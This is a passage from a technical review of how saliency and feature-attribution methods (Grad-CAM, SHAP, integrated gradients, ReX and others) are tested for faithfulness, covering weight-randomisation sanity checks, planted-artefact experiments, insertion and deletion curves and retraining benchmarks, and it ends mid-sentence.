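Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had learned nothing useful. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until no trained weights remained, and compared the map at each step with the original. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones.

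"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, and of smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It trained only the smaller networks on shuffled labels.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changes | changes a lot |
| Grad-CAM | changes | breaks up into more separate patches |
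| Integrated gradients | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation computes the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Multiplying its map by Grad-CAM's gives the detailed picture in which a cat's stripes stand out. This combined picture also stayed the same when the weights were replaced with random ones, so its fine detail is not evidence that a network learned to use the stripes.

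Adebayo and colleagues explain the surviving outlines with a tiny network that passes one 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel give a positive result. In a uniform area, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some of these heat maps.

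Integrated gradients can also produce outlines because of its baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero, so in a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, only the digit can show up in the map, whatever the weights are. Training does affect which scores are positive and which are negative. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the maps still looked alike when they compared only the sizes of the scores.

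### Measuring the change

Whether a method passes can depend on how researchers measure similarity. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but one of their four measures, SSIM, makes this less clear. SSIM compares the brightness and local patterns of two pictures, and by this measure Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

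The problem is worse for smooth maps with no negative values. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, randomised all the weights and compared the maps from before and after by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps are the same apart from overall brightness. The transformer's built-in map scored 0.963, even though the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. RISE maps also had a cosine similarity close to 1, although the ranking of their patches had changed.

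For example, suppose a map of four patches has the scores 10, 11, 10 and 10 before randomisation and 10, 10, 10 and 11 after it. The most important patch has changed, but the cosine similarity between the two maps is still 0.998 because the scores have a large part in common. RISE scores also have a large common part, since each is an average of the classifier's confidence and none can be negative.

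The results for SHAP are mostly good. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP's maps change when the model's weights are randomised. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps. The correlation was 0.11 for SHAP and 0.30 for both plain gradients and integrated gradients.

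KernelSHAP and ReX should pass this test easily because they calculate their scores from the network's outputs, so we would learn little from applying it to them.

### When a map ought to stay the same

A map that hardly changes after the model's weights are randomised can still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network can respond to the digit too, so the maps for the trained and untrained networks may both be correct to highlight it. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the middle.

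Yona and Greenfeld therefore made tasks for which a trained network should use a different part of the picture from an untrained one. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, and the correct label was always the class from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, the label was "espresso". They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, whereas it highlighted both photographs for an untrained ResNet18 and for one trained only on ordinary photographs.

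In another task, the network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. Guided backpropagation's map for a whole digit differed clearly between the trained and untrained networks, although the method had failed the original test on the same kind of image. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it on suitable tasks.

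Their evidence is a set of example maps that they judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warn against, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The original result still matters in practice, because someone who applies guided backpropagation to an ordinary photograph could get a convincing map from a completely broken network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One problem is that noise scores best. SSIM contains the factor

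$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far the two maps rise and fall together within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each map varies, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero and so is the whole factor. The maps then count as completely different, which is the best possible result. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

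Another problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. The network is $g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the part that keeps its trained weights and $g$ is the randomised part. If $\varphi(x)$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the network's output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after $g$ is randomised, and this alone makes the two maps similar.

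Areas that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues calculate that, when the weights are random, a group of inputs has about a 3% chance of contributing more than an equally large group that is at least ten times as active.

In a ResNet, the change can be even smaller, because skip connections carry information past each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The network had barely changed, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

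Ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation also conflicted with the results of a masking test. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the classifier's confidence. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) identified patches that affected confidence more than those identified by plain or integrated gradients. Some of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, which ranks poorly under randomisation, but their mathematical arguments do not depend on that involvement. They accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the maps change at all.

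Another result from the 2020 experiment supports them. Leave-one-out, which masks one feature at a time and records how the output changes, had the highest correlation after randomisation, 0.49. It can miss causes when there is a backup, but it measures the network's responses, so it certainly depends on the model. It would therefore be wrong to rank it below SHAP because its map changed less.

Even as a yes-or-no check, the test can catch problems. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and found that the maps from SplitLRP, a new relative of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some similarity is expected, since the convolutional layers had not changed. But the last three layers turn the features into scores for particular classes. If randomising them barely changes how the map ranks the pixels, the map can hardly explain why the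 network chose one class over another.

### Passing is not enough

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey take the same view of both tests. For example, a program could use a network's weights as the starting point for a random number generator and colour the image with the results. Its maps would change completely with the weights, but they would not explain the network's decisions.

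Grad-CAM passes both tests, according to Adebayo and colleagues, but in the hidden-strip experiment it highlighted animals in a part of the image that could not affect the output.

Maps that depend more on the learned weights do not reliably match the object better either. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on a larger collection of images. Pretraining made explanations depend more on the learned weights. Its effect on the share of a map's highest-ranked pixels inside the relevant area, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, was mixed. For a ResNet-50 that classified pets, Grad-CAM's share inside the animal's outline rose from 37% to 46%. For lung infections, GradientSHAP's share inside the area marked by clinicians fell from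 22% to 20%.

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a map that follows the weights in an honest test may still mislead.

### Networks with a planted rule

To check whether a map is correct, researchers need to know what caused the network's decision. Training a network on images in which one class carries an artefact, such as a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, does not ensure that the artefact causes its decisions. The network may rely on medical signs instead, and a map that did not highlight the watermark would then be correct.

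Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that an earlier test with dogs and birds on different backgrounds assumed that the network used only the background. A network trained on those images could achieve high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone, so high accuracy does not show which one it uses. They make a similar objection to the benchmark in Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which reported that some methods tend to highlight features that are not important.

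Zhou and colleagues solved this by making the original image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each photograph a new label by tossing a coin. They then altered part of every image with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignores the alteration can expect to be right only half the time, so a network that does much better must be using it.

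Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, each with one kind of alteration, and 70% of them were right on more than 95% of the test images. For these networks, they calculated what share of a map's total absolute score fell inside the area that the alteration could affect. They included the same area in unaltered images, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as a clue.

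The share of scores inside the altered area should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested (plain gradients, smoothed gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered area covered 40% of the image. A random map would have averaged 40%, so SHAP's maps partly reflected the rule, but almost a third of their scores still fell outside that area.

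The expected 100% is probably too strict for some alterations. A network may detect an unusually bright area by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case changing the surroundings would also affect the output. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which the network can recognise without such a comparison. Grad-CAM has another disadvantage because its grid for a ResNet-34 has only 7 by 7 cells. If the altered area is thin, the enlarged map will extend beyond that area even when Grad-CAM has picked the right cells.

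The results during training are harder to excuse. A network had to rely more on the alteration as its accuracy rose, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently with accuracy. For every other combination of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy, so a map could look much the same before and after the network learned the rule.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alteration was, for example by changing the font size of the watermark. SHAP assigned higher attribution to larger watermarks, although the network relied on small ones too. Users most need help finding the small ones, because they can often spot a large watermark without a heat map. The maps also tended to mark the watermark's location more clearly when the watermark was present than when its absence led to a negative label. Someone looking at a negative X-ray might therefore never learn that the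 label depended on the absence of a watermark.

In another experiment, they kept some of the original labels, so that the bird was a useful clue again. If the label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, the bird alone allows an accuracy of at most about $r$. Suppose the network is always right and needs only the alteration. Dividing its accuracy above chance by the Shapley rule gives the alteration a share of at least

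$$1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.7$, this is 80%. As $r$ rose, SHAP's scores clearly fell for watermarks but not for the other alterations, and many maps lay outside the permitted range. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying because SHAP itself approximates Shapley values. But their formula divides a network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides one output for one image, so the two sets of shares can differ even if SHAP makes no error.

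They advise doing a dry run before explaining the real model. For the pneumonia network, an engineer could shuffle the labels of the X-rays, paste a metal token onto all the positive ones and train a network with the same design. If Grad-CAM missed the token on that network, it would mean little if it also failed to highlight a token on the real one. If it found the token, the engineer would have evidence only about marks of that kind. The dry run helps less with a shortcut that nobody suspects, because someone has to think of the artefact first.

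Researchers still often use heat maps without testing whether the maps follow changes in the model. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) conclude from Grad-CAM maps in *AgroVisNet* that their plant disease classifier relies on damaged parts of leaves and not on the background. That may be true, but the maps would be stronger evidence if Grad-CAM highlighted the background for a copy of the classifier that had to use it.

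### Formulas with known answers

Logical formulas allow a more exact test, because researchers can calculate how much each variable mattered. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated 10 random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables. Every input had 12 true-or-false values, so at least two had no effect on the result. They trained a network to give the right answer for all 4,096 possible inputs, then compared each explanation method's scores with the true responsibility of every variable.

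They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how two sets of scores divide a total of 1. It is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The table gives the average for formulas with 10 variables. The monotonic formulas use only "and" and "or". The others may also contain "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

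| Method | Monotonic formulas | Non-monotonic formulas |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Plain gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX, the version of ReX for formulas, came closest to the truth for every size and both kinds of formula. But the comparison favours B-ReX because the researchers defined the truth as responsibility, which B-ReX tries to calculate. The other methods aim to calculate something else, so they can do worse in this comparison even if they calculate it perfectly.

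The three-patch bus classifier shows how large this effect can be. Under the study's definition, patches A, B and C each have a responsibility of 1/2, so each gets a third of the total. The exact SHAP values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The divergence between these two sets of values is 0.057 with natural logarithms and 0.082 with base-2 logarithms. An error-free SHAP calculation would therefore score worse on this formula than B-ReX's average of 0.009 for monotonic formulas with three variables.

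SHAP's results probably also contain real errors. The researchers ran the other methods from the Captum library with its default settings, under which KernelSHAP makes only 25 masked copies. With 12 inputs there are just 4,096 possible copies, so they could have calculated exact Shapley values. Comparing SHAP's results with those values would have separated estimation errors from the difference between Shapley values and responsibility.

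B-ReX may also have had an easier object to explain. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues write that they trained the networks to test gradient-based methods. B-ReX masks a variable by setting it to "Unassigned", and the study's three-valued logic lets formulas handle this value. For instance, "false and unassigned" is false, while "true and unassigned" is unassigned. This suggests that B-ReX ran the formula itself rather than a trained network, although the paper also says that each method ran on a model for each formula.

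If B-ReX did run the formula, the gradient methods had a different task, because they were explaining a network. A network can match a formula on every combination of true and false inputs and still behave in many different ways at values in between, where the formula is undefined. Gradients depend on that behavior, so a gradient method could describe the network correctly and still score lower for not matching the formula.

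The study's second measure defines the truth by an older rule instead of by responsibility. The rule counts a variable as relevant if changing it would change the part of the formula it belongs to. A method succeeds on an input if it gives its highest scores to exactly the relevant variables. On three simple formulas, B-ReX succeeded on at least 98.6% of inputs and beat every other method. But on a formula that joins two exclusive ors with "and", B-ReX succeeded on 63.8% of inputs and plain gradients on 77.4%.

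The definition alone therefore doesn't explain B-ReX's advantage, but the advantage doesn't hold for every formula. All the methods had trouble with a longer formula that alternated "exclusive or" with "and". With 10 variables, B-ReX picked out exactly the relevant ones for 38% of inputs, compared with 24% for plain gradients.

These results support ReX's approach to searching for causes more than its maps of photographs. A formula gives a definite output for every input, so these tests avoid the unreliable outputs a network can give for a mostly grey image. B-ReX also divides its inputs differently from ReX and uses the older definition of responsibility.

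### SHAP inside a language model

Researchers can also compare SHAP scores with the effects of direct interventions, as Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* for features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero at any one time. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

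SHAP gave each feature a score for its contribution to the probe's answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured a feature's real effect by increasing it inside GPT-2 and recording how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.256 for the size of the effect, which is weak, and −0.054 for its direction, which is no better than chance.

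The low correlations count less against SHAP than they seem to, because the scores and the effects belong to different models. SHAP explained the probe, and for a linear probe its values are exact. The interventions changed GPT-2, which might not use a feature to choose between "wonderful" and "awful" even if that feature helps the probe recognise a positive review. The correlations are good evidence that an explanation of a probe need not hold for the model the probe reads from.

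The lack of agreement in direction has an even simpler explanation. For each feature, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, this average is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean over those sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean over the 100 sentences that served as the baseline. Both groups are random samples from the same collection, so the two means should differ only by chance. The sign of the average is then nearly random, and it could hardly have predicted the direction of anything. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

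SHAP values for single sentences avoid the averaging and are closer to how people use SHAP on images. For these, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero and looked only at those active in the sentence. For the linear probe, the average correlation was 0.202 for size and 0.144 for direction. Both are still weak, although the mismatch between the probe and GPT-2 remains.

In the same study, with a slightly more complex probe, the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none of them predicted the measured effects well. Methods that use the same probe and similar calculations can share the probe's errors, so similar maps from several methods do not confirm that any of them is correct.

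In a last experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature that had responded to the edit above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, this fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues saw the same imbalance with watermarks. In both cases, the scores were better at identifying something present in the input than at showing that the model had responded to something missing.

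## Which method does best when pixels are masked in the order it gives?

ReX does best at keeping the label with as few pixels as possible, but gradient methods usually do better at lowering the classifier's confidence quickly. To compare methods, researchers rank the pixels by each method's scores, then run the classifier repeatedly as they reveal or mask pixels in that order.

An insertion curve starts from a fully masked image and shows the confidence in the original class as pixels appear, highest score first. A deletion curve starts from the complete image and shows the confidence as pixels disappear in the same order. The area under each curve is the average confidence. If a ranking puts the important pixels first, confidence should rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so researchers usually prefer a large insertion area and a small deletion area. They can also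 stop the insertion when the classifier returns to the original label and count the visible pixels. ReX uses this procedure as its last step, and it works on a map from any method.

As an example, we can calculate these measures for the three-patch bus classifier, which needs either patch A or both B and C. We use its output as the confidence and connect the steps with straight lines.

| Order | Output as patches appear | Insertion area | Output as patches disappear | Deletion area | Patches visible when the label returns |
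|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 2 |

For the order A, B, C, the insertion area is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.83. The order B, A, C is as good as A, B, C on deletion, but no better than B, C, A on insertion. So even with three patches, rankings that tie on one measure can differ on the other.

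### The June 2026 comparison

Chockler and colleagues compared nine methods on ResNet50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt. One method, NoiseTunnel, averages the integrated gradients maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The test images came from ImageNet, VOC2012, ECSSD, and a set of ImageNet photographs with black patches added. To make the curves comparable across images, Chockler and colleagues divided each one by the classifier's confidence in the complete image.

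The table gives their averages for ImageNet. "Size" is the share of the image that is visible when the label returns.

| Method | Size, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Size, vision transformer | Size, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33.6% | 6.2% |
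| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 0.76 | 0.13 | 39.0% | 11.2% |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX had the smallest average size in all twelve combinations of network and image collection. Its lead over Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt was only half a percentage point, or about 250 pixels. ReX was also more consistent there, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points compared with 5.5 for Grad-CAM.

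On insertion, ReX led in seven of the twelve combinations, and LIME led in the other five, including all four with the vision transformer. A likely reason is that LIME fits its scores to the classifier's confidence, while ReX checks only whether the top class stays the same.

The insertion areas above 1 arise when pixels that lower the classifier's confidence come last. Chockler and colleagues see this as a sign of an accurate ranking. But those pixels also helped to determine the original confidence, and a ranking gets a higher insertion score by putting them last.

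### Did KernelSHAP measure Shapley values?

KernelSHAP's last place on ResNet50 is very weak evidence about Shapley values. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool at its default settings, and Captum's defaults give KernelSHAP only 25 masked copies, far too few to score every colour value separately. They don't mention giving KernelSHAP superpixels, which would have reduced the number of scores.

KernelSHAP's results look like those of a random ranking. Its insertion and deletion areas differ by no more than about 0.01 in all twelve combinations. A random order should produce this pattern because the visible pixels are a random sample however many have changed, so on average the insertion curve is the deletion curve run backwards.

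The comparison with LIME also suggests that the settings explain SHAP's poor result. Captum's KernelSHAP reuses its LIME code and differs mainly in how it chooses and weights the masked copies, yet LIME's sets on ResNet50 were a tenth the size of SHAP's. A gap that large would be surprising if both programs had received the same superpixels and plenty of copies. A fair test of SHAP would use a few dozen superpixels and at least several hundred copies, so this benchmark is not good evidence that Shapley values suit images badly.

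KernelSHAP's failure also provides a rough baseline for chance. By that standard, Grad-CAM did worse than chance on the vision transformer, where it needed 62.8% of the image and KernelSHAP needed 54.8%. Grad-CAM can give a blank map, which contains no ranking, for a transformer that predicts from a class token. This may have happened here. If so, the result is a reason to be careful about using Grad-CAM on such networks, but it doesn't measure how well Grad-CAM ranks regions.

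Random pixels are also a slightly unfair baseline for a coarse map. Revealing scattered pixels shows the whole image faintly, while revealing one solid region after another may show only background for many steps. Revealing random blocks the size of Grad-CAM's cells would be a better control.

### Outlines and black patches

VOC2012 and ECSSD include hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On VOC2012, ReX led easily. With ResNet50, 64% of the pixels in its sets were inside the outlines, compared with 32% for both Grad-CAM and NoiseTunnel. On ECSSD with the same network, Grad-CAM led with 67%, followed by LIME with 65% and ReX with 62%.

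This contrast is odd because Grad-CAM's sets cover about 8% of the image in both collections, and ReX's cover about 4%. ReX's share inside the outlines also hardly changes, but the shares for Grad-CAM and LIME double. Nothing about the methods obviously explains this, so someone needs to rerun the comparison to check the large lead on VOC2012. Even if the lead holds, overlap with the outlines measures only plausibility.

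The images with black patches are more informative, because the patches did not change the label and a sufficient set should not need them. Chockler and colleagues measured the share of each set that lay outside the patch:

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 97.4% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 91.9% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| RISE | 88.0% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
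| LIME | 89.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.1% | 92.0% | 87.0% |

Even a random ranking would score high on this test, because most of the image is outside the patch. KernelSHAP scored about 92% on every network, even though the average size of its sets varied from 38% to 66% of the image. The patches therefore probably cover about 8% of the image, which would make 92% the chance level. Only ReX scored clearly above that. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's sets contained almost twice as much of the patch as random pixels would, perhaps because the patches were near the object and Grad-CAM's coarse map of the object covered part of them.

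The test is fairly easy for a method that masks pixels, because replacing a plain black patch with a plain grey one removes no detail. But LIME and RISE also mask pixels, and they did worse than chance. ReX's result is some of the better evidence for it in the benchmark, although it shows only that ReX avoids a large blank patch, not that it avoids every irrelevant pixel.

### How much does ReX's lead prove?

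ReX tries to minimise the size of its explanations, so it has an advantage on that measure. Grad-CAM or SHAP could perfectly compute what it is designed to compute and still need more pixels. Insertion also gives higher scores to rankings that recover the class early from a masked image, so it is not an independent check.

A small set of pixels can also leave out much of what determined the confidence. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, a very small set kept the label, but restoring the original confidence took 82% of the image. A user who wants the smallest set that keeps the label has good reason to choose ReX, but the benchmark doesn't show that ReX is better at finding everything that contributed to the decision.

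ReX's developers also designed and ran the comparison. ReX's documentation lists a separate comparison on brain scans by Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025), but Kelly and Chockler co-wrote that one too. According to Chockler and colleagues, LIME did badly on those scans because its superpixels had no medical meaning, while ReX doesn't need them. No outside group seems to have published an evaluation of ReX. The code and images are public, so an outside group could repeat the benchmark with better settings for KernelSHAP and a proper random control.

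### The dispute over deletion curves

GradientSHAP had the smallest deletion area in eleven of the twelve combinations, and NoiseTunnel had the smallest in the other. ReX did much worse. On ImageNet with ResNet50, its area was 0.34, compared with 0.26 for KernelSHAP, whose order was nearly random.

Chockler and colleagues reply that a large deletion area can reflect several sufficient sets in the image rather than a bad explanation. Their photograph of a starfish has four such sets, with an insertion area of 0.97 and a deletion area of 0.32. Their photograph of a bison, which has only one important region, has a deletion area of 0.10. If ReX's map marks all four parts of the starfish, masking pixels in the map's order takes a long time to remove them all. They argue that a map can get a small deletion area on such an image only by hiding the other sufficient sets, which leaves the remaining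 pixels in a nearly random order.

A classifier that needs either patches A and B or patches C and D shows that they are partly right:

| Order | Output as patches appear | Insertion area | Output as patches disappear | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 |
| A, C, B, D | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |

Every other order gives one of these two results. Starting with a complete pair is best for insertion and worst for deletion, while starting with one patch from each pair is worst for insertion and best for deletion. No ranking can do well on both, so a large deletion area does not show that ReX has failed.

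But the order with the smaller deletion area masks A and then C, which removes the label because it breaks both pairs. Finding that order requires knowing about both pairs, so it isn't random and doesn't hide anything. A and C form a necessary set, which is different from what ReX looks for. Deletion is therefore more useful than insertion to an engineer who wants to know what to cover to change a diagnosis.

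Two photographs are also weak evidence that several sufficient sets explain ReX's results in general. MultEX counts such sets, so one could test this directly by checking whether images with more of them have larger deletion areas.

Gradient methods may also do best because their maps are scattered. Masking scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole picture, while masking one solid region leaves the rest intact. This would explain why KernelSHAP's nearly random order beat ReX, LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM on deletion for ImageNet with ResNet50. GradientSHAP has a further advantage because it estimates how the score changes as pixel values move from the original image towards a baseline, which is close to what a deletion curve measures.

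### Broad maps against sharp ones

Two studies from 2026 used these curves to compare Grad-CAM with its sharper variant, Grad-CAM++. *AgroVisNet*, by Mandal and colleagues, classifies plant diseases, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* classifies hand signs. Both masked pixels by blurring them, averaged their results over 200 images, and included a random ranking, which the ReX benchmark lacked.

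| Images | Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM | 0.888 | 0.081 |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM++ | 0.774 | 0.110 |
| Hand signs | Random | 0.605 | 0.211 |
| Leaves and roots | Grad-CAM | 0.932 | 0.356 |
| Leaves and roots | Grad-CAM++ | 0.925 | 0.340 |
| Leaves and roots | Random | 0.902 | 0.225 |

For hand signs, Grad-CAM's broader maps did best on both curves. They had also done best when the network was shown only the highlighted region, but that test favours larger regions. The curves depend only on the order of the pixels, so they are stronger evidence that the network used more of the hand than Grad-CAM++ marked.

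The results for plants are much less clear. Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ by only 0.007 on insertion and did worse on deletion, where a random order beat both. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture, so masking one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible. They therefore put more weight on insertion and on the drop in confidence when the network is given only the highlighted region. That drop averaged 42% for Grad-CAM and 62% for Grad-CAM++.

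Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after deletion had given the unwelcome result. Insertion barely separates the methods from chance either, and the random control used only 50 images. The two studies share two authors and use similar small networks, so they don't confirm each other independently.

### Retraining after masking

A network's confidence may fall on a masked image because the image has lost evidence or because it differs too much from the training images. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), tries to separate these effects. They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked share with an average colour, and train a new network on the altered images. The new network has learned from masked images, so if its accuracy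 falls more than it does after masking random pixels, the ranking has identified informative pixels. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

ROAR can misjudge a heat map because it tests a new network, which can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose the pneumonia network relies on the metal token and a heat map correctly marks it. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray reveal the hospital, so a network retrained without the token could identify the hospital from the rest of the image. Its accuracy would hardly fall, and ROAR would give the correct map a bad score.

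The shape of a mask can also reveal the class. If a method marks a handwritten 3 perfectly, masking those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the digit from the hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) propose a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes the mask's shape harder to recognise by replacing each masked pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it takes far less computing time than ROAR and tests the original classifier. But filling a large gap this way produces a smooth patch that may still be unusual input for the network.

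ROAR, ROAD and the ordinary curves can therefore rank the same maps differently without any of them being wrong. ROAR measures how much information about the class is left for a new network to learn, while the others measure how one network's output changes under a particular kind of damage. Even the kind of damage can matter. In the silicon wafer study, masking with a blur instead of zero reversed the order of the networks.

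### When a method searches for the best score

Gu and colleagues report that the highest insertion and deletion scores now come from methods that search for them directly. The simplest, a greedy search, tries each region of the image, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats this with the remaining regions. Ranking all 64 of their regions takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the classifier.

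A greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, samples many fixed-size sets of regions and gradually favours regions that keep appearing in the best sets. In one example, where a model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about an image, starting the ranking from a set found this way raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889.

Such a score shows that the search works, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the method used the same test to choose its answer. The same problem arises when ReX is judged by the size of its sets. A better check is to test the chosen pixels under conditions the search did not use.

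Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, found sufficient sets using several baseline values, then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes. The pixels in the sets changed with the baseline, and no baseline was best for every network and image collection. For one photograph of an ibex, four baselines gave four sets that the network labelled "ibex", but none of them included any part of the animal.

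Chanchal and colleagues' own method switches off the parts of the network that process the masked area, so it needs no baseline colour. Its sets usually kept their label on more of the plain backgrounds. On other photographs, even these sets kept the label only about 20% of the time, although the researchers had required them to keep at least 90% of the original confidence when finding them. Some failures are unsurprising, because the new photograph contains its own object that competes for the label. Still, a set that is enough on a blank background is usually not enough in another real scene, and you can't tell this from the size of the set.

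## Does a heat map that looks right show what the model used?

Doctors who check a heat map usually compare it with the place where they would have looked themselves. This tests whether the map is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Suppose a network labels a brain scan "tumour". The network may rely on the tumour or on something else, such as the background typical of one scanner, and the map may be right or wrong about this:

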